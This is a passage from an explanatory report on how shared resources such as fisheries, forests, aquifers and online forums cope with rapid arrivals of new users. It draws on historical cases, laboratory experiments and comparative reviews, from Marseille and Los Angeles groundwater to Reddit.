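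Grisel uses the case to dispute the political scientist Robert Axelrod's claim that cooperative groups can resist clusters of defectors by refusing to cooperate with them. This refusal did little harm to the Catalans, who could cooperate with one another. But the Prud'homie also gave them few reasons to join. It wanted them to pay a tax that partly repaid old debts, and for almost 70 years it offered them no vote. Offering them equal rights early might have worked better, although nobody tried it.

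Grisel concludes that competition between the groups damaged the fish stock as well as the institution. The evidence that the stock was damaged is weaker and consists mostly of accusations. The Prud'homie blamed small hooks, and the Catalans blamed the locals' dragnets, which destroyed young fish and eggs. An outside observer also criticised the dragnets in 1769. The records are much better evidence that the Prud'homie lost its authority over part of the fishery, even though it had all eight principles.

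### Experiments with newcomers

Marseille had debts, new gear and an ambivalent king as well as newcomers, so researchers cannot isolate the effect of any one of them from that case. Laboratory experiments make it possible to isolate a single factor, although the newcomers in them are usually students who play for an hour or two.

Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, studied a game in which each player picks a number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. Each player's pay depends on their own number and the lowest number anyone picks. Everyone earns 90 cents if all choose 7, but a player who chooses 7 loses 30 cents if anyone else chooses 1. Choosing 1 always earns 30 cents. Pairs usually settle on 7, while large groups almost never do.

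Weber ran five sessions with 12 players from the start, and the lowest choice fell to 1 in all five. Another 12 sessions began with two players, and others joined, usually one at a time, until there were 12. The newcomers knew the lowest choice in every earlier round in nine of these sessions, and knew nothing about earlier rounds in the other three.

| How the group reached 12 players | Sessions | Lowest choice when the group first had 12 players |
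|---|---|---|
| Grew, with informed newcomers | 9 | 7 in three sessions, 3 to 5 in three, 1 in three |
| Grew, with uninformed newcomers | 3 | 1 in all three |

In the uninformed sessions, the lowest choice had fallen to 1 by the time there were eight players. At least six of the ten newcomers in each session chose a number below 7 on their first turn. Seeing a list of past results was often enough for newcomers to do better, presumably because everybody knew that everybody else had seen it. They did not need to meet the older players or earn their trust.

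Treating each session as one observation, the difference between informed and uninformed groups could arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive. The groups grew at similar speeds, so the comparison tests the effect of information. Weber also mentions a separate experiment in which four players acted as managers and decided how fast to grow. All four grew too quickly at first, and the lowest choice fell. Two of them started again more slowly and reached 12 players with lowest choices of 6 and 7.

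In *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (2017), Yang, Xu and colleagues used a similar game that rewarded larger groups and let players leave groups and groups merge. Most communities ended up with large groups that coordinated well. Small founding groups seemed to set a norm of full effort, and players who doubted it at first eventually followed it.

These games are easier than a commons in that a player earns most by choosing 7 if everybody else does. In a fishery, a user can gain by taking more while the others hold back. So besides the reassurance that others will cooperate, which a newcomer to Weber's game also needs, a newcomer to a fishery needs a reason not to take more.

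Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach included that temptation in a well-known 2006 experiment. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated it in seven European countries and describe the original design in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023). In the original, 84 participants in seven groups of 12 played 30 rounds. At the start of each round, every player chose between two communities. In both, players received 20 tokens and could put some into a shared pot, which grew by 60% before being divided equally among everyone in the community. In a community of 12, a player got back only about 0.13 of each token contributed, and so always earned more by keeping it.

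Only one of the communities allowed sanctions. Its members could spend a token to take three from somebody else, or to give somebody one. Most players avoided it at first, and those who joined earned less. By the last round almost everyone had moved there:

| Original experiment | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Players who chose the community with sanctions | 37% | 93% |
| Average contribution there (out of 20 tokens) | 13.0 | 19.3 |
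| Average contribution in the community without sanctions | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Average earnings with sanctions | 39.2 | 51.4 |
| Average earnings without sanctions | 44.3 | 41.9 |

The community with sanctions grew from 31 members to 78 across the seven groups, so most of its final members were newcomers. They must have adopted its norm almost completely, since the average contribution was close to the maximum. They did so within 30 rounds, without knowing who the others were.

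Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people. In five of the seven laboratories, the results met all three of their criteria for a successful replication. In Oxford only 64% of players chose sanctions in the last round, and in Oxford and Warsaw the community with sanctions did not earn significantly more. In Valencia the community with sanctions took more than ten rounds to become the better choice.

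This is the best experimental evidence that newcomers need not destroy a norm, even when they outnumber the founders. But the conditions were favourable. Players could see what everyone in their community had contributed, punishment was cheap, and nobody could escape it by leaving mid-round. They also knew how much each community earned, and they joined the one with sanctions because they wanted to live under its rules. The Catalans, by contrast, came to Marseille for its fish and its customers, and its court could not make them pay.

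### Migrants and forests on Buvuma Island

Field studies of migrants agree more with the Marseille case than with the laboratory experiments. *Commons Management in Migrant Communities*, by Ssekajja (2021), cites Katz (2000) and Curran and Agardy (2002) for the claim that immigration weakens local institutions. To test this claim, Ssekajja surveyed 293 heads of households in 12 communities on Buvuma Island, in the Ugandan part of Lake Victoria. The island had lost much of its forest to charcoal, timber and farming. The national forestry authority had three staff there to protect more than 4,000 hectares, so the rules depended heavily on local support.

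There were three kinds of communities. Most people in the old villages had been born there. The new villages, founded between 2004 and 2009, consisted mainly of immigrants who intended to stay, while the camps consisted mainly of immigrants who intended to leave.

| | Old villages | New villages | Camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time lived there | 29.7 years | 5.1 years | 4.5 years |
| Plan to leave | 7% | 10% | 84% |
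| Support the government's forest rules | 89% | 48% | 54% |
| Trust others in the community to support them | 85% | 41% | 36% |

The new villages were much more like the camps than like the old villages, which they should have resembled if people protected forests mainly because they expected to benefit later. The difference remained after Ssekajja accounted for age, education, ethnic mix and several other factors. He concludes that people lacked a shared past in which to build trust. A local leader from one of the new villages told him that people found it hard to stop cutting trees because "even if one restrains himself, others will cut the forest".

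All four camps in the survey were older than the new villages, dating from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s. But their residents kept changing, and turnover dilutes norms in the same way as growth. If a fifth of the residents left each year, and the untrained people who replaced them took five years on average to learn the norms, the trained share would settle at 50% without any growth in the camp.

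The condition of the forests fits this account. Residents had set up their own working forest committees at only four of the ten reserves Ssekajja lists, and most of those four were beside old villages. Forestry officials estimated that these four had lost 10% to 30% of their valuable trees since 2000, while the other six had lost 50% to 100%.

The study cannot establish that mistrust caused the losses. Ssekajja asked about attitudes only once, and people who oppose a rule may also like to think that their neighbours oppose it. Settlers who arrived after 2000 may have cleared forest for homes and fields, which would link new villages with damaged forests whatever people thought of one another. Following the same settlers for ten years would be a better test, because their support for the rules should rise if they just need more time.

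### Newcomers who make their own rules

Some newcomers with no shared past have built institutions together. Ssekajja reviews studies of frontier settlements, including the mining camps of the California gold rush, where strangers agreed on codes for who could work which piece of ground. Scholars disagree about why this worked. Some think the miners already had similar ideas about property, while others think they needed some rule to avoid fighting and took one that was available.

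The miners had an advantage over the Catalans because they had no older community to fight with and could make rules that suited them. They also differed from the settlers of Buvuma because, as Ssekajja points out, the frontier studies mostly concern private claims, which are easier to govern than a shared harvest. A miner needed to know only where his neighbour's ground ended, which he could see for himself. Strangers who share a forest have to agree on how much each may cut and then check whether the others comply.

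## Groundwater: many new wells and a decline that is hard to see

Checking on other users is even harder when the commons is an aquifer, a layer of sand, gravel or rock that holds water underground. Where the law sets no limit, a landowner can drill a private well without anybody's consent, and neighbours cannot see how much it pumps. The water also moves, so a farmer who pumps quickly can draw it from beneath the next farm. Ostrom, who did fieldwork in the groundwater basins of Los Angeles around 1960, described the result as a pumping race. As on Maine's urchin ledges, anyone who held back only left more for rivals.

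### How overuse stays hidden

An aquifer's safe yield is the average amount of water that flows into it in a year. Pumping more than that, called overdraft, does no obvious harm at first, because a large aquifer may hold many years' supply. The water table falls slowly and unevenly. *Rapid groundwater decline and some cases of recovery in aquifers globally* (Jasechko, Seybold and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 170,000 monitoring wells and found water levels falling fast in some places and stable or rising nearby. A well owner therefore cannot judge the state of a whole aquifer from one well.

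Fishers usually get an earlier warning than well owners, because a boat catches less as fish become scarcer. A well can often deliver about as much water as before until the water level drops below the pump. Pumping costs rise as the level falls, but each owner causes only part of that increase and shares it with everyone else.

Published reports first described groundwater depletion in Iran in the 1970s, but *Decline in Iran's groundwater recharge* notes that unpublished national measurements show some plains were losing water as early as the 1950s. At the time, farmers were replacing their qanats, sloping tunnels that let groundwater flow out by gravity, with deeper wells.

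A simple calculation shows the harm from a late warning. Suppose an aquifer holds 100 years' worth of inflow, and nobody notices the overdraft until five years' worth is gone. Pumping starts at the safe yield and then grows at a steady rate.

| Growth in pumping | Time before anybody notices | Pumping by then, compared with the safe yield | Cut needed to stop the decline | Time left until the aquifer is empty, if growth continues |
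|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 21 years | 1.5 times | 34% | 55 years |
| 10% a year | 9 years | 2.3 times | 57% | 18 years |
| Doubling every year | 2.7 years | 6.3 times | 84% | 3.6 years |

Faster growth leaves less time to make a rule, and it also makes the rule harder to accept because the necessary cut is larger. Most farms could perhaps survive a cut of a third, but few could survive one of 84%. Measurement helps with both problems. If pumpers noticed the loss when it equaled one year's inflow instead of five, the necessary cut at 10% growth would be 33% instead of 57%. The calculation leaves out the rising cost of pumping, which would slow extraction in practice, and assumes that pumpers can reach all the water.

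It also leaves out permanent damage. As water leaves an aquifer, the ground can compact, so it never again holds as much water, and the land above may sink. Near a coast, pumping the water table below sea level lets seawater in, and owners have to abandon their wells.

### The race under Los Angeles

California's law made the delay worse. Landowners had rights to the water under their own land, and anybody else, such as a water company serving a city, could take only the surplus. But a company that openly took more than the surplus for five years acquired a right that outranked the landowners'. A landowner could therefore win a lawsuit only by suing after the surplus was gone and before the five years were up. Nobody knew how much water there was or how much the others pumped, and the California Supreme Court had ruled in 1921 that falling water tables were not enough to prove a shortage.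 So lawyers advised their clients to pump what they needed and defend the pumping later.

Pumping grew quickly. Blomquist (1987), in *Getting Out of the Trap*, compared four basins in the area. In West Basin, on the coast, the overdraft rose from about 20,000 acre-feet a year in the 1920s to 60,000 in the early 1950s. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover one acre a foot deep.) In neighbouring Central Basin, it almost doubled from 77,000 acre-feet in 1950 to 149,000 in 1960. The group of pumpers in both basins was fairly stable after the Second World War, so most of the later growth probably came from existing users pumping more.

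Pumpers in three basins eventually agreed on limits. An attempt in San Bernardino County, to the northeast, failed.

| | Raymond Basin | West Basin | Central Basin | Mojave area, San Bernardino County |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 40 square miles | 170 square miles | 277 square miles | 15 basins in a county larger than nine US states |
| Users | 31 pumpers | About 500 parties to the lawsuit | About 750 well owners | A few large pumpers and many small ones |
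| Overdraft | From 1913 | From 1920 | From 1942 | Reported in some basins in the 1950s |
| Lawsuit | 1937 | 1945 | 1962 | 1966 |
| First limits | 1944 | 1954 | 1962 | None when the lawsuit stopped in 1974 |
| Final judgment | 1944 | 1961 | 1965 | None from this lawsuit |

In the three successful basins, overdraft continued for 20 to 34 years before any limit took effect, and much of that time passed before anyone went to court.

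The pumpers in **Raymond Basin** had the easiest task because one of them, the city of Pasadena, pumped as much as all the others combined and so had a strong reason to act even if the others did nothing. Pasadena had replenished the basin with floodwater from 1914 to 1923, partly to benefit its neighbours, and in the 1930s it tried to negotiate a voluntary cut. When that failed, it sued. The court asked a state agency to measure the basin, which took almost six years and cost about $53,000. The agency found withdrawals were a third above the safe yield. Within six months of the draft report, all but two of the 32 parties had signed an agreement.

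Most of the time between the lawsuit and the agreement therefore went to establishing the facts. The lawsuit also meant that if talks failed, a judge might give one side nearly all the water, whereas before it the pumpers would have gone back to racing each other to pump. The pumpers agreed to treat all claims as equal and to cut their pumping by the same proportion.

West Basin had more pumpers and a worse problem. In the early 1940s wells along the coast turned salty, but many owners inland believed the trouble was local. A 1944 study found no underground barrier to stop the seawater from spreading. By the time the state's engineers had traced the pumping of some 500 parties, withdrawals had reached 90,000 acre-feet a year. The engineers estimated the safe yield at 30,000, and even the people who wanted limits refused to cut their pumping by two-thirds.

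A committee of lawyers and engineers settled on a cut in pumping of about 25 to 30%, which it thought businesses could survive. To reassure pumpers that they would not be cutting back alone, the agreement took effect only after the holders of 80% of the rights had signed, which took until November 1954. Water levels began to rise at once, except under the city of Hawthorne, which refused to sign and saved at least $100,000 by pumping more. The final judgment of 1961 limited Hawthorne's pumping too, and according to Blomquist (2016), the case lasted until 1964.

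The choice of a base year shows how a slow negotiation can reward users who pump more while it continues. The committee based each party's share on its pumping up to 1949, because using 1944 would have required deeper cuts. Between those years, the total that pumpers could claim rose by 44%. The California Water Service Company, one of the three that had started the lawsuit, had not increased its pumping after 1944 and so received a smaller share. It refused to sign but voluntarily kept to the limit.

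The delay also left West Basin with rights to about 64,000 acre-feet a year, roughly twice the safe yield. Closing the gap required imported water, and engineers had to inject fresh water through a line of wells along the coast to keep seawater out of the aquifer.

**Central Basin** went from lawsuit to interim agreement in only ten months. Its pumpers had formed an association in 1950, hired private engineers to collect data, and largely settled the terms before they went to court. They had also watched their neighbours. Their lawsuit cost about $450,000, compared with an estimated $3 million in West Basin. A precedent can therefore shorten the rule lag considerably. Even so, seawater had already moved two miles inland along the basin's short southern coast.

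In all three basins, the court's watermaster checks the meters and sends every pumper a yearly list of how much each one took. When the Moneta Water Company repeatedly exceeded its limit in West Basin, the watermaster devoted several pages of an annual report to the violations, and the company soon complied. The courts stopped newcomers who pumped without first buying a right. In *The Evolution and Performance of Groundwater Management Institutions in Southern California*, Blomquist (1992) reviewed seven managed basins in the region and found compliance so good that nobody had needed to punish a violator, even where limits were almost fifty years old. The Water Replenishment District of Southern California still works under the Central Basin judgment of 1965, which the court has amended and continues to supervise.

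### Why San Bernardino failed

The Mojave Water Agency, a special district, began with the same tools as its neighbours and hired a lawyer who had worked on the West and Central Basin cases. But its staff treated 15 basins, some of them unconnected, as one. They negotiated mainly with farms and firms that pumped at least 500 acre-feet a year, which left out most small pumpers.

They also went to court before people agreed that there was a problem. In 1964 the agency called overdraft in the Mojave River basins an "unquestionable fact", while the state's water department denied that there was any in two of the largest. No association existed in which pumpers could argue this out. The dispute led to several recall elections, and the agency suspended the lawsuit in 1974. Overdraft continued as the region grew. By the late 1980s every agency had documented it, but the area still had no limits,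 and no means of distributing the imported water to which it was entitled. (The courts did later rule on Mojave water rights, and in 2014 California passed a law that requires local agencies to manage important basins sustainably.)

Blomquist attributes most of the failures in the region to attempts to apply a ready-made formula or to act before people agreed on what the problem was. This suggests that the rule lag has a minimum, since an official can file a lawsuit in a day but the agreement that makes limits work may still take years. The comparison cannot separate the effect of haste from that of size, because the Mojave area was also much larger and more varied than the other three. Research described by the Environmental Defense Fund supports a role for size. Among basins with similar benefits from cooperation, larger ones were more likely to fail.

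The successes also had unusual advantages. In West Basin, 19 of the roughly 500 parties pumped about 85% of the water, so an agreement among a few of them could cover most of the pumping. The cities and water companies could not move elsewhere, and they could afford to hire engineers and buy imported water. California had only 24 court settlements of this kind, covering 32 of the state's 430 basins (Ayres 2016). The Los Angeles cases show that pumpers can stop a race, but most basins had not done so through a court settlement.

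### Orange County left the door open

Orange County, just south of Central Basin, never limited pumping or closed entry. It had more than 1,000 pumpers as late as 1970. By 1949 its average groundwater level was below sea level, and salt water eventually reached three and a half miles inland. Its water district taxed every acre-foot pumped and used the money to buy imported water, which it let soak into the ground. It also built a line of injection wells to block seawater. Water levels recovered from their 1956 low.

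This is a counterexample to the idea that a commons with open entry must decline. A new pumper did little lasting harm as long as the tax paid to replace the extra water. But the scheme depended on someone having water to sell. Blomquist warned in 1987 that a drought half as long as the last one could quickly return the basin to its 1956 level, because imports would shrink as pumping increased.

### Large farms in rural Arizona

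The San Simon Valley in southeastern Arizona shows what can happen when people see the danger but cannot keep new users out. Local farmers asked the state in 2015 to stop new irrigation, and the state refused. *A decade after Arizona rejected San Simon groundwater protections* (Derr, 2026) reports that landowners and companies have since submitted 154 applications for high-capacity wells, more than in the previous 35 years combined. Applications have therefore come in at over three times the earlier yearly rate.

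The valley now loses about 50,000 acre-feet more water each year than nature replaces, roughly what 150,000 Arizona homes use. Parts of the valley are sinking, and the aquifer has permanently lost some of its capacity to store water. An application may not lead to a working well, so the number of applications does not measure how much of the loss the newcomers caused. The farmers gave their warning before most of these applications were filed. The delay that followed came more from their lack of authority to act than from hidden overuse, and the divers of Puerto Peñasco failed because they lacked the same authority.

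Restrictions elsewhere probably made the rush worse. The nearby Douglas basin adopted stricter controls in 2022 and the Willcox basin in 2025. Investors then looked for land with fewer limits, much as the urchin buyers had moved from coast to coast. Mark Cook, a San Simon farmer, called the valley "the only place that's unregulated down here with agricultural potential". A rule that protects one basin can speed up entry into the next, unless the state acts in both at about the same time.

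In September 2026 Arizona formally acknowledged a new petition from San Simon's farmers, which could lead to a permanent ban on irrigating new farmland. The state's power to impose such bans had been in doubt. Two investment firms with ties to developers in Utah and Nevada sued after the state restricted new irrigation in the Hualapai Valley, in northern Arizona (Derr, 2026, *Hualapai Valley Lawsuit Tests Arizona’s Authority to Protect Vulnerable Groundwater Basins*). In November 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the state's authority (Fischer, 2026, *Court sides with Arizona in key ruling for groundwater regulation*).

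The state can also decline to use its powers. Fischer reported in October that the Arizona Supreme Court would not force the governor to have officials study whether the San Pedro basin needs more oversight (*Court won't order AZ to study if San Pedro basin needs groundwater*, 2026).

A ban on new farmland would stop one kind of growth in San Simon, but it would not end the overdraft, because existing farms could keep pumping. In Willcox, where the state has begun to regulate existing farms, officials want them to use 10% less water. Davis reports in *State pushes 10% water use cut for farmers in Willcox Basin* that the aim is to halve the overuse by 2075, so some overdraft would remain even then.

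Even long-standing regulation does not guarantee that officials know the condition of an aquifer. The Tucson area was supposed to bring its groundwater into balance by 2025, but Davis (2026), in *Has Tucson met its groundwater goal?*, reported that the state did not know whether it had.

### Aquifers that recovered

Groundwater is falling in many places, though not everywhere. Jasechko and colleagues studied 1,693 aquifer systems and found that since 2000 the water level had dropped by more than 10 centimetres a year in 36% of them and risen by more than that in 6%. For 542 systems they could also compare this century with the period from 1980 to 2000:

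| Change between the two periods | Share of aquifer systems |
|---|---|
| Falling, and now falling faster | 30% |
| Falling, but now more slowly | 20% |
| Falling before, but rising now | 16% |
| Rising in both periods | 13% |

Most of the remaining fifth had been rising and began to fall. Pumping is not the only cause, since more than 80% of the systems where the decline sped up had also received less rain. But fast declines were most common under farmland in dry regions, where irrigation depends heavily on wells.

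Recovery is usually slow. Falling water levels in these systems dropped by an average of 20 centimetres a year, while rising ones gained 5. At those rates, an aquifer takes 20 years to regain what it loses in five years.

The best-documented recoveries had different causes. The table draws on Jasechko and colleagues, a policy brief from the International Association of Hydrogeologists (IAH 2024), and UC Santa Barbara's *Why some regions are winning the fight against groundwater depletion*.

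| Place | What changed | How this affected pumping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangkok, Thailand | Fees for pumping and licences for wells | Made pumping costlier and put new wells under control | Decline of the 1980s and 1990s reversed |
| Eastern Saq, Saudi Arabia | Policies to reduce farms' demand for water | Probably reduced pumping | Decline slowed |
| Abbas-e Sharghi, Iran | Water diverted from a dam | Gave users another source | Decline reversed |
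| Albuquerque, United States | River water brought from another basin | Replaced some pumping | Water level recovering |
| Beijing, China | Water from the south, more recycled water, and a ban on industrial pumping from deep aquifers | Replaced some pumping and banned some | Shallow and deep aquifers recovering |

Bangkok is the clearest case in which rules on wells and pumping reversed a decline. Elsewhere, much of the recovery came from extra water. *Global cases of groundwater recovery after interventions* (Jasechko, 2026) reviewed 67 recoveries around the world and found that 81% involved another source of water. Two-thirds combined different kinds of measures. Reporting on the same review, the Los Angeles Times (2026) noted that groundwater in several Californian areas had rebounded after canals or pipelines brought in more water decades ago. Wet weather can also help. According to the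 Jackson School of Geosciences' *Study Shows Groundwater Gains in Arizona*, part of that state's recovery from the heavy pumping of earlier decades was due to an unusually wet period in the 1980s and 1990s.

The 67 cases show that recovery is possible, but not how often the same measures fail, because Jasechko selected successes rather than examining everything communities had tried. They also offer limited reassurance where pumping is growing quickly, because demand may keep growing after a new pipeline opens. Green Bay, Wisconsin, built a pipeline from Lake Michigan in 1957, and its aquifer recovered for a while. Additional demand then lowered the water level again for decades, until the city built a second pipeline in 2006, more than twice as long as the first.

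## How strong the pattern is, and where commons survived rapid entry

Jasechko's groundwater cases were all successes, and most of the failures in earlier sections have the opposite selection bias. Researchers wrote about Maine's urchins and Mawelle's nets partly because what happened there was striking, and they would have had less reason to write about a village that absorbed fifty new boats without trouble. These cases show that rapid entry can ruin a commons, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

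To find out how often commons collapse under rapid entry, researchers would have to pick commons without knowing how they fared, measure how quickly users arrived, and compare the outcomes. No published review appears to have done this. Several reviews have, however, compared many commons and measured conditions that often accompany rapid entry, such as unclear boundaries and large groups.

### Too many causes and too few cases

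Agrawal (2002), in *Common Resources and Institutional Sustainability*, compared three influential attempts to explain why some communities succeed in managing commons. Robert Wade studied 31 irrigation villages in South India, Ostrom used 14 cases, and Baland and Platteau drew on a wide range of published research. Together they named 24 separate conditions for success. According to Agrawal, none of the three mentioned population change in their conclusions.

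Agrawal added conditions from the wider literature, bringing the list to 33. Three concern speed: demand for the resource should change gradually, links to outside markets should change gradually, and users should have time to adapt to new technology. Agrawal did not test them but urged researchers to study rates of change as well as levels.

A list that long is hard to test. Even the best-known studies usually have 15 to 30 cases, fewer than the number of possible causes, and 33 causes can form 528 pairs. If a community fails after its population doubles, and in the same years it gets a new road and loses a good leader, a small sample can't show which of these changes mattered. A researcher who recorded only the population would attribute the whole failure to the newcomers.

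### What clear boundaries are worth

The largest test of Ostrom's principles is Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*. They collected 91 studies published after Ostrom's 1990 book, which gave them 77 usable cases from forests, fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. They marked each case as a success if it reported good long-term management of the resource, and as a failure if collective management had clearly broken down. They then recorded whether each principle was present, splitting three of the eight into two parts. These are the results for six of the eleven items:

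| Condition | Successes where it was present | Successes where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules on who may use the resource | 31 of 39 (79%) | 2 of 24 (8%) |
| Clear limits to the resource itself | 22 of 31 (71%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 (96%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Users can help to change the rules | 20 of 27 (74%) | 6 of 22 (27%) |
| Graduated penalties | 13 of 20 (65%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
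| Nested organisations | 27 of 40 (68%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |

Knowing who may use the resource mattered much more than knowing where the resource ends. This fits the accounts of Puerto Peñasco and Kino Bay, where everybody knew the location of the fishing grounds but had no way to keep other boats out.

Fourteen of the 77 cases are missing from the first row because the information in the original studies was absent or ambiguous. Including them could not close the gap. Even if all 14 had been successes without clear rules on membership, the success rate in the right-hand column would rise only to 42%.

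Other weaknesses are harder to dismiss. Cox and colleagues relied on the original researchers' accounts, and a researcher explaining a failure has a reason to look for a missing boundary. The causation could also run the other way, since a community that has stopped cooperating will probably stop guarding its boundaries. Some critics also think that Ostrom's boundaries are too rigid, although they do not recommend open access. Herders in the African Sahel, for example, share overlapping zones and negotiate access as they go.

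The review did not record how fast the number of users grew or how large the groups were. Clear membership also does not guarantee slow growth. Before 1940, Mawelle had firm rules about who could fish, but the number of nets still more than doubled.

Gutiérrez, Hilborn and Defeo (2011), in *Leadership, social capital and incentives promote successful fisheries*, studied 130 fisheries that communities managed jointly with governments. They scored each on eight outcomes, including community empowerment, sustainable catches and the abundance of fish. Forty percent did well on at least six of the eight, and 17% on one or none. They found the factors in the title important, but none of these measures how quickly new users entered. The results show that shared management often works, at least among fisheries that had adopted it and been studied.

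### The size of the group

Studies of group size are more relevant to the question, because a group that grows quickly soon becomes large. The best-designed is *Nonlinear effects of group size on collective action and resource outcomes* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2013). In China's Wolong Nature Reserve, officials assigned forest parcels to groups of 1 to 16 households and paid them to watch for illegal logging. If officials found logging that a group had not reported, every household in it lost some of its payment. Households could not choose their group, so the more cooperative ones could not gather in groups of a particular size.

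The researchers surveyed 156 households and compared maps of forest cover from 2001 and 2007. Households in groups of eight or nine worked the most, at about nine days a year each. Forest cover grew most, by 15.8%, where nine households shared a parcel.

Each extra household in a group made a member 15% more likely to do no monitoring. But larger groups were also more likely to punish this free riding, and strong punishment cut it by about half. Small groups had too few people to enforce anything, and in the largest groups the temptation to leave the work to others outweighed the effect of punishment.

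Doubling the number of households can therefore raise or lower the forest gain, depending on the group's starting size. By the study's fitted curve, going from four households to eight raises the gain from about 13% to 16%, while going from eight to 16 lowers it to about 11%. Even the largest groups gained forest, though only two parcels had more than 14 households. The best size will differ elsewhere, because few communities have a government that pays them to keep watch.

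Yang and colleagues measured group size but not growth. Each group's size was set from the start, so the study cannot show what happens to a group of eight households when eight more join a month later.

### Communities that split

*Group size in social-ecological systems*, a 2018 study by Casari and Tagliapietra, used historical records from hundreds of communities in the Italian Alps that shared forests and pastures. The region's population more than doubled over about six centuries, but the average size of a group hardly changed. Atlas of Science's *A tipping point in the size of human groups for successful cooperation* explains that this was because communities that grew too large split into two or more that governed themselves. Others stayed together but added layers of organisation and replaced informal arrangements with written rules.

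These communities also restricted who could join, and their commons survived. But later research on the same region found that members' daughters gradually lost the right to inherit a share of the commons, although women kept their private property. The researchers attribute this to inequality and migration pressure rather than to religion or changing attitudes, since a woman who married an outsider could bring him in as a user.

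Splitting is a good defence where land can be divided and there is time to divide it. The Alpine communities had plenty of time. A population that doubles or triples in six centuries grows by less than 0.2% a year, about a tenth of the slowest rate in the earlier doubling table.

### Machakos

Machakos, a dry and hilly district of Kenya, is the usual counterexample to gloomy predictions about population growth. Colonial officials in the 1930s thought its farmers were destroying the soil. Mary Tiffen, Michael Mortimore and Francis Gichuki reported in *More People, Less Erosion* (1994) that the population then grew roughly sixfold by 1989, while farmers terraced the hillsides, planted trees and produced more per person. Agrawal lists this book among works that find population growth less harmful than many scholars assume.

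Critics have pointed out that Machakos is close to Nairobi. Wages from the city paid for many of the improvements, and households without these wages often fell behind. Even if the recovery was as broad as Tiffen and colleagues argued, most of the improved land was on family farms. A farmer who built a terrace kept the extra crop, whereas a fisher who leaves a scallop on the reef may lose it to the next boat.

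Machakos therefore supports Hayami and Kikuchi's view that scarcity can lead people to look after land better, but it is little evidence about shared resources. The population growth was also not fast by the standards of this subject. It grew sixfold in a little under 60 years, which is about 3% a year, or a doubling every 23 years. That gave farmers a generation to learn from each other.

### What arrives along with new users

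When new users arrive at a commons, other conditions are usually changing too. *Seeing the forest through the trees*, a report on Nepal's community forests, says that population growth and government mismanagement were together putting new pressure on the forests by the 1970s. The mismanagement goes back to 1957, when the state nationalised the forests, according to The Wealth of the Commons' *Community Based Forest and Livelihood Management in Nepal*. A researcher who compared the forests in 1950 and 1975 would find more people and fewer trees, and could easily miss the change of ownership.

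The later history suggests that the change of ownership mattered a lot. In 1978 Nepal's government began handing forests back, and about 16,000 user groups, which include roughly a third of the population, came to manage a quarter of the country's forest area. Similarly, a study of 275 rural communities in the region found that local institutions strongly influenced how population and economic pressure affected resources, according to a chapter on Nepal hosted by FAO.

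Rapid entry coincides even more often with access to new markets. A road and an ice factory reached Mawelle at about the time outsiders began to buy shares, and foreign buyers arrived before the crowds of divers in both Maine and Yucatán. Agrawal found scholars deeply divided about the effect of population, but much closer to agreement that stronger links to markets tend to harm shared resources. Markets give people who once took only what they could eat a reason to take more to sell. One study reviewed by Cox and colleagues surveyed 48 irrigation communities in South India and found that those with closer ties to towns and markets generally cooperated less. Some of the damage that case studies attribute to newcomers may have come from prices that would have tempted the old users too.

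Important growth can also occur without an increase in users. Barnett and Anderies (2014), in *Weak feedbacks, governance mismatches, and the robustness of social-ecological systems*, returned to Port Lameron, a Nova Scotia fishery that Ostrom had called fragile. They note that few researchers have revisited old cases. The fishery had an estimated 99 fishers in the 1970s and 91 in 2012. But the inshore boats, once less than 3 metres wide, now averaged 4.6 metres, and the share of income from lobster had doubled to 82%. The fishery's institution had also weakened. The government had not recognised the fishers' customary rules, and the fishers had largely stopped taking part in decisions.

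The entry rates that researchers do report are often rough. The figure for Celestún is one official's estimate, and Maine's doubling time is based on landings, which also rise when existing divers dive more often.

### Forums that survived a flood

Some of the fastest well-measured surges of human users happened online. An internet forum is an unusual commons because reading a post uses nothing up, but readers' attention and the time of the volunteers who remove spam and insults are limited. Each careless post uses a little of both, leaving less for everyone else.

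The best-known failure is Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. New university students joined every September and annoyed the regulars, but after a while they either learned the customs or left. Then, in 1993 or 1994 (accounts differ), the internet provider America Online gave all its customers access, and newcomers began arriving constantly, which the groups could not absorb. Users called this the "Eternal September". It fits the model of enforcers and newcomers in the section on norms, though nobody measured how much the groups declined.

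Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016), in *Surviving an "Eternal September"*, studied a forum that came through such a surge. NoSleep is a section of the website Reddit where people write and read horror stories. Its membership grew suddenly into the millions, and the participants they interviewed described no major trouble. The researchers proposed three reasons:

- The forum had an active and well-coordinated group of moderators, the volunteers who enforce its rules. They had prepared for the surge, as the researchers add in Community Data Science Collective's *Testing Our Theories About Surviving an “Eternal September”* (2017).
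- Ordinary members wanted to protect the immersive atmosphere of the stories and helped to correct newcomers.
- Software limited the damage from posts that broke the rules.

Interviews with participants are likely to miss people who disliked the change and left. *Better When It Was Smaller?* (Lin, Salehi and colleagues, 2017) avoided this problem by analysing 45 million comments from ten Reddit forums, including NoSleep. In 2013 and 2014, Reddit had begun subscribing every new user to these forums automatically. One of them, NotTheOnion, grew from about 240,000 subscribers to more than 3 million in a year, doubling about every three months.

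The researchers compared the year before the change, the six months around it and the year after.

| Measure | Around the change | In the following year |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of a comment (votes for minus votes against) | Fell by 0.35 | 0.30 higher than before |
| Share of comments complaining about bad posts | Fell by about 0.1 percentage points | Stayed about 0.1 points lower |
| How distinctive the forum's topics were | No clear change | No clear change |

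Scores were also 0.61 higher in months when moderators deleted more than about a tenth of all comments. This comparison accounts for lasting differences between forums, so it is reasonable evidence that strict moderation helped.

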